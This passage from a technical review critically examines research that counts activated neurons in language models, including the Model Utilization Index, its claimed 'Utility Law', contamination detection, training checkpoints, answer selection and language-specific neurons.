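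The MUI has no such test, because no one knows the true value of a model's effort. Researchers could instead choose k by how reliably it distinguishes between models. They could split a benchmark into two random halves, calculate every model's MUI on each half, and look for values of k that give the same ranking on both halves. This would rule out thresholds at which the ranking is mostly noise, though it wouldn't prove that the MUI measures effort.

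Without an agreed k, a study should publish enough for readers to see how much depends on it:

- The exact rule. This includes what k is a percentage of, whether each token or each response has its own cut-off, and the resulting number of places per layer. It also includes any shortcuts. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen and colleagues disclose that they take the top 64 neurons in each layer before choosing the top 500 overall, to save computation. This could change the result if one layer held more than 64 of the top 500.
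- Results for a wide range of k, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent, with all other settings unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski also plot the activation cut-off that each of their values implies in every layer.
- Rank correlations within each benchmark, along with the pairs of models that change places.
- The average share of neurons that one problem activates at each k.
- An estimate of the uncertainty, which researchers can get by repeatedly drawing random samples of the problems and recalculating the MUI. At 0.1 percent, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B differ by 0.4 points on MMLU, and the published results don't show whether a different sample of problems would reverse them.

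## What has been concluded from counts of activated neurons, and do the conclusions hold?

Cao and colleagues conclude from their MUI results that better models use fewer neurons, which they call the Utility Law. They also use MUI to rank models, detect leaked test questions, monitor training and measure how varied a dataset is. Other researchers count activated neurons only within a single model, where differences in architecture can't distort the comparison.

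### The Utility Law

Cao and colleagues plotted models' accuracy against their MUI over six benchmarks (all except MMLU), leaving out models specialized in code or mathematics. They then fitted a curve:

MUI = −3.534 ln(P) + 26.049

where P is accuracy in percent. At perfect accuracy the curve gives an MUI of 9.77 percent, and every halving of accuracy adds about 2.4 points.

The curve can't be right for very weak models. It rises without limit as accuracy approaches zero, but a share of neurons can't exceed 100 percent. This flaw is minor in practice, because the formula passes 100 percent only at accuracies below a billionth of a percent. A bigger problem is that real models with very low accuracy don't have a high MUI. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B solved 4.3 percent of the HumanEval problems with an MUI of 0.8 percent, lower than any of the 16 models in the main results. The original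 Qwen2.5-7B solved 71.3 percent with an MUI of 0.9 percent, while a version that had nearly lost the ability to code solved 2.2 percent with an MUI of 1.0 percent. This makes sense, because a model that gave the same wrong answer to every problem would activate nearly the same neurons each time.

Cao and colleagues suggest that 9.77 percent may be the lowest MUI to expect from an ideal model, but say the value may not be precise. This value depends on the test set as well as on k. The six benchmarks contain 14,666 problems, and adding more could only raise each model's MUI. On MMLU alone, every model with a published figure in the main results activated at least 14.6 percent of its neurons.

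The inverse relationship itself could still hold for ordinary models. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy and MUI, calculated from the published results. The first column covers the six general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that provide most of the evidence for the law. The second adds the four general-purpose models with 13 or 14 billion parameters (Vicuna, Llama-2, Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5).

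| Benchmark | Six models, 7–9B | Ten models, 7–14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | −0.83 | −0.52 |
| MATH | −0.83 | −0.28 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.89 | −0.15 |
| HumanEval | −0.53 | 0.01 |
| MBPP | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| BIG-bench Hard | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| MMLU | −0.66 | 0.02 |

Among the six smaller models, the correlation between MUI and accuracy is negative on every benchmark, although with so few models only the ARC result is statistically significant. When the larger models are included, the correlation nearly disappears on four of the seven benchmarks, mainly because the two 14B Qwen models are accurate and have a high MUI. Cao and colleagues describe the larger models' results as "basically consistent" with their claims, but these figures don't support that.

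*Beyond Benchmarks* reports a similar trend within families of mixture-of-experts models, where later releases were more accurate and had a lower MUI. It takes this as a sign that a low MUI reflects an ability to generalize, assuming the newer models do generalize better. It also suggests that the low MUI of GPT-OSS may explain why GPT-5 performs well in everyday use, but GPT-5 is a different model, and the paper did not measure its neurons.

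No independent group seems to have recalculated the MUI across models by the end of 2026. The closest thing to a new test is *NEX* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Cao. *NEX* compared 19 versions of Qwen3-4B, all with the same architecture. Two were the published Instruct and Thinking models, and the other 17 were blends of their weights. The researchers divided each response into blocks of 32 tokens, counted the neurons in each block that hadn't been active earlier in the response, and then identified stretches where many new neurons became active.

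Accuracy was highest at about 11.6 such stretches per response and lower on either side, and this inverted U explained 90 percent of the variation in accuracy. The number of stretches is a different measure from the MUI, so the result doesn't directly contradict the Utility Law. But it suggests that using fewer new neurons isn't always better, even when architecture plays no part. To rank the models, the team had to consider whether each model later reused its new neurons.

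### Does the index improve a ranking of models?

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the MUI helps rank models. They ranked nine models by accuracy alone and by a combined score (accuracy divided by the square root of the MUI), then compared both rankings with a reference order. Averaged over six benchmarks, the Spearman correlation with the reference was 0.864 for accuracy alone and 0.894 for the combined score.

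Cao and colleagues judged the MUI against a reference order that wasn't independent of it. They set the order by hand, guided by their plot of accuracy against MUI. They rejected Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, because it favors certain styles of response and closely tracks results on GSM8K.

Even by this standard, the improvement depends on one benchmark, ARC. The combined score agreed with the reference better than accuracy alone did on GSM8K, ARC and BIG-bench Hard, equally well on MATH, and less well on both coding benchmarks. Without ARC, accuracy alone would have the higher average, at 0.903 against 0.896 for the combined score. The gain on ARC comes almost entirely from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which moves from sixth place to second and is first in the reference ranking.

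The test also left out the larger models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has the highest ARC accuracy of any model in the paper, 91.5 percent, but its MUI of 10.0 percent gives it a combined score of 28.9. Adding it to the nine models would place it seventh of ten, behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy is 82.1 percent. A better test would use a reference chosen independently of the MUI, such as results on new, unpublished problems.

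### Leaked test questions

A model can do well on a benchmark because its training data included the test questions. Cao and colleagues claim that such contamination raises the MUI along with accuracy. To test this, they fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on the test questions and answers from the two coding benchmarks and the other on those from the two mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the MUI, in percent, on the leaked benchmarks before and after fine-tuning.

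| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0 → 2.2 | 1.7 → 1.5 | 4.3 → 4.6 | 5.5 → 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 2.4 | 3.5 → 3.8 | 5.0 → 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.9 → 1.9 | 1.6 → 2.0 | 2.4 → 2.8 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

The MUI rises in ten of the twelve cases. It falls for Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 on MBPP, even though their accuracy rises from 24.8 to 49.7 percent and from 57.9 to 69.1 percent, respectively. A rule that flagged contamination by a rising MUI would miss both cases. Many of the increases in MUI are also small compared with the jumps in OLMo's MUI from one checkpoint to the next.

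A rising MUI doesn't distinguish training on leaked questions from legitimate training either. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, solves 34.1 percent of HumanEval with an MUI of 2.0 percent. The contaminated Llama 2 solves 35.4 percent with an MUI of 2.2 percent. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that leaked data and targeted training have much the same effect on the benchmarks concerned.

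They look for the difference on unrelated benchmarks instead. They call a model "evolving" if its accuracy rises and its MUI falls, "accumulating" if both rise, "coarsening" if its accuracy falls and its MUI rises, and "collapsing" if both fall. They report that contaminated models collapse on ARC and MMLU, and that they saw collapsing only under contamination.

Their results don't support this. Accuracy and MUI both fall in only four of the twelve comparisons on ARC and MMLU, and three of those four involve Qwen2.5, the model they used as their illustration. Llama-2 shows coarsening instead after training on the mathematics questions: its accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.2 to 43.9 percent while its MUI rose from 17.6 to 25.8 percent.

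Collapsing also occurs without deliberate contamination. The published Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct has lower accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks outside GSM8K and MATH, and a lower MUI on four of them. On BIG-bench Hard, for example, accuracy falls from 66.0 to 29.1 percent and the MUI from 6.6 to 3.7 percent. Cao and colleagues describe this model as coarsening, citing HumanEval, the only one of the five on which its MUI is higher.

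These comparisons also require a clean version of the model, which someone who suspects a published model of contamination usually doesn't have.

### The index during training

Checkpoints from one training run share an architecture and a tokenizer, so comparing them avoids most of the problems of comparing different models. Cao and colleagues measured eight checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and intermediate versions. They report that the model accumulated until about 3 trillion training tokens and then evolved. The table shows four of the checkpoints, with values in percent.

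| Benchmark | MUI, 0.5T | MUI, 3T | MUI, 3.5T | MUI, final | Accuracy, 0.5T | Accuracy, 3.5T | Accuracy, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 16.8 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 5.5 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 15.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.4 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 79.8 |
| HumanEval | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| MBPP | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 20.8 | 29.3 |
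| BIG-bench Hard | 6.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| MMLU | 16.7 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 24.0 | 42.5 | 53.7 | 59.2 |

The final checkpoint differs from the earlier ones in more than the number of training steps. Cao and colleagues list it as a first-stage checkpoint at step 928,646, but they give it the name of the released model, OLMo-2-1124-7B. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' technical report, the released model also had a second stage of training. After pretraining it on 3.9 trillion tokens, the developers trained it further in three separate runs of 50 billion tokens each, using higher-quality data, and averaged the results.

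The two versions perform very differently. *How2Everything* (2026) tested both on writing instructions for everyday procedures. The version at step 928,646 scored 10.4, and the released base model scored 22.3. The jump in GSM8K accuracy from 16.8 to 68.2 percent therefore almost certainly means that Cao and colleagues tested the released model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the contents of the second-stage data, which include the GSM8K training problems. These are very similar to the test questions, though not the same ones.

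The fall in MUI doesn't depend on this last checkpoint, because between 3 and 3.5 trillion tokens, still within pretraining, the MUI fell on all seven benchmarks while accuracy rose on six. After the second stage, the MUI was lower on two benchmarks, unchanged on two and higher on three. These results are some evidence of a late decline, but most of it comes from one step between two checkpoints.

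The second stage's results on GSM8K seem to contradict the idea that targeted training raises the MUI. After training on GSM8K problems and other mathematics, the model's accuracy quadrupled, but its MUI fell slightly.

Over the whole training run, the trend is the opposite of what the Utility Law predicts. The final model is more accurate than the first checkpoint on every benchmark, and its MUI is higher on six of the seven. Cao and colleagues also suggest that a rising MUI may be a sign that other abilities are declining. But between 0.5 and 3 trillion tokens, the MUI rose on six benchmarks while accuracy rose on all seven. A developer who took that rise as a sign of decline might have changed the training data unnecessarily.

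*Beyond Benchmarks* found a similar rise and fall in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the same institute, over checkpoints from 0.5 to 5 trillion tokens. On GSM8K, the MUI began to fall after 1 trillion tokens, while it was still rising on ARC and MMLU. On MBPP, it never began to fall. The paper suggests that the model may have needed more code in its training data. Training a second model with more code would test this, but the paper doesn't report such an experiment.

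These interpretations may be right, but they would fit almost any result unless researchers predicted the direction of the change in MUI in advance. For example, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has a lower overall MUI than the older DeepSeek-V2 and attributes this to better generalization. On MBPP, the newer model's MUI is higher, at 6.3 against 4.9 percent, and the paper attributes that to an emphasis on coding.

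### Measuring how varied a dataset is

The MUI is more reliable when the model stays fixed and the data change. Cao and colleagues needed about 600 problems from mixed areas to match the MUI of 1,200 from one area. Adding code to mathematics raised the MUI slowly, while adding general tasks raised it quickly. Harder problems didn't have the same effect. On MATH, problems from the hardest of the five levels gave a lower MUI than an equal number spread over all five.

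These results show that the measure agrees with ordinary labels such as subject and skill, but not whether it improves on them. To test that, one could train two models on equally large datasets, one chosen by subject labels and the other by MUI, and compare the results.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

A model can answer the same question many times with different results, because it picks each token partly at random. The usual way to choose one answer is a majority vote. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen and colleagues choose by activated neurons instead:

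1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. The top 500 neurons for each token, combined over the whole answer, form the answer's set of activated neurons.
3. For each pair of answers, the method calculates the overlap between their sets.
4. It selects the answer with the highest total overlap with its nearest neighbors, the answers most similar to it.

A simpler version skips the last two steps and selects the answer with the fewest activated neurons. The table shows percent accuracy on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average is the expected accuracy of picking one of the 64 answers at random.

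| Model and benchmark | Average | Majority vote | Highest overlap | Fewest neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME | 74.6 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA | 66.3 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME | 70.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 58.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME | 51.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
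| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GPQA | 59.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

Both methods beat the average in all six rows, so the activated neurons carry information about which answers are correct. The overlap method performs about as well as majority voting, except with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME, where it gets seven fewer problems right.

Majority voting doesn't work for programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. A method based on neurons would therefore be most useful for code, but the results there are weaker. Chen and colleagues write that their approach consistently beats the average on coding, but the overlap method does so in only five of nine comparisons (three models on three benchmarks), and choosing the fewest neurons does worse than the average in seven. They suggest this is because code has many valid solutions and draws on a wider range of knowledge. So even within one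 model, fewer activated neurons are a good sign on some tasks but not on others.

The method can also save computation. Chen and colleagues used about 98 percent fewer tokens when they chose among the answers after only 32 tokens and let the model finish just the chosen one. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still solved 80.0 percent of the AIME problems with the overlap method, but that is only about three problems more than the average, so part of the gain could be luck.

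Chen, Chen and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh later used the same kind of signal to select example problems for people to annotate and include in a model's prompt (*Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs*, 2026). Their method groups problems by the overlap of their activated neurons, then favors those in each group that activate many neurons, on the assumption that the model is more likely to get these wrong. In one comparison, accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B was 32.7 percent, against 32.5 percent with randomly chosen examples. With Qwen3-8B it was 41.8 against 38.8 percent, but results varied by about 7 points from run to run. This is weak evidence that the neuron count helps, especially since the grouping could account for some of the gain.

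### Neurons for particular languages

Researchers also use activated neurons to find the parts of a model that handle a particular language. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, did this for English and 11 programming languages, using an existing method called language activation probability entropy. It measures how often each neuron's gate value is above zero in each language, then divides these frequencies by their sum to get shares pₗ. The neuron's score is the entropy of the shares:

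entropy = −Σ pₗ ln pₗ

A neuron active on 60 percent of tokens in one language and 5 percent in each of two others has an entropy of 0.51. If it were active on 30 percent of tokens in each of the three, the entropy would be 1.10, the maximum for three languages. A low value means the neuron favors one or two languages.

The method uses two percentile cut-offs. A neuron must be among the 1 percent with the lowest entropy, and its activation frequency in at least one language must exceed the 95th percentile of all activation frequencies. That percentile corresponds to being active on 53.1 percent of tokens in CodeLlama 7B and 55.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the number of selected neurons varied between languages, Kargaran and colleagues instead took about 400 for each language.

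Percentile cut-offs have the same limitation here as in the MUI, because they select neurons whether or not any are specific to a language. Evidence that the neurons are specific has to come from masking. When Kargaran and colleagues masked the neurons selected for English, the models' predictions of code got only slightly worse. The method also selected about 400 neurons each for C# and Java, but they couldn't find neurons for either language that could be removed without harming predictions of the other programming languages.

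The zero cut-off for gate values is also questionable in these models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this cut-off ignores differences among negative values and in how strongly a neuron is active. It instead compares the full distributions of a neuron's gate values in each language and selects neurons whose distributions for some languages overlap little with those for the rest. The selection again uses a percentile cut-off, usually the lowest 1 percent.

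In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing neurons' values with their average in other languages did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language when the new method chose the neurons as when the entropy method did, measured on Wikipedia text. Replacing the values of the entropy method's English neurons had no measurable effect, while doing so for the new method's English neurons raised the model's loss on English by 1.47, more than quadrupling its perplexity. Most of the neurons associated with Chinese were also used for other languages, mainly Japanese.

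The study also varied the percentile and gave the competing methods the same number of neurons each time. Damage became less specific to the target language as the percentile rose, but the new method did better than the others at every setting. This is much better evidence than a result at a single cut-off.

Masking can also test whether neurons are specific to a type of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for tasks in four domains, including language and physics. The neurons selected for a language task overlapped by an average of 9.9 percent with those for other language tasks and 1.0 percent with those for tasks from other domains. Masking the neurons selected for language tasks reduced performance on those tasks about 44 times as much as on the others.

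Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, studied the neurons that languages share. For each language they took a fixed percentage of neurons, those active most often, so differences in set size couldn't affect the overlap. Arabic shared more neurons with Hebrew, a related language, than with Swahili.

They then used the shared neurons to choose a "bridge" language for the prompt when a model translates words between two other languages. Across 15 language pairs, this improved word translation by an average of 6.0 percent over a prompt without a bridge. But the method chose English for nine of the pairs in Llama 3 and seven in Mistral. Naming English as the bridge had already raised Llama 3's Arabic-to-Hebrew accuracy from 47.0 to 64.5 percent, so much of the improvement may come from having a bridge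 at all rather than from using neurons to choose it.
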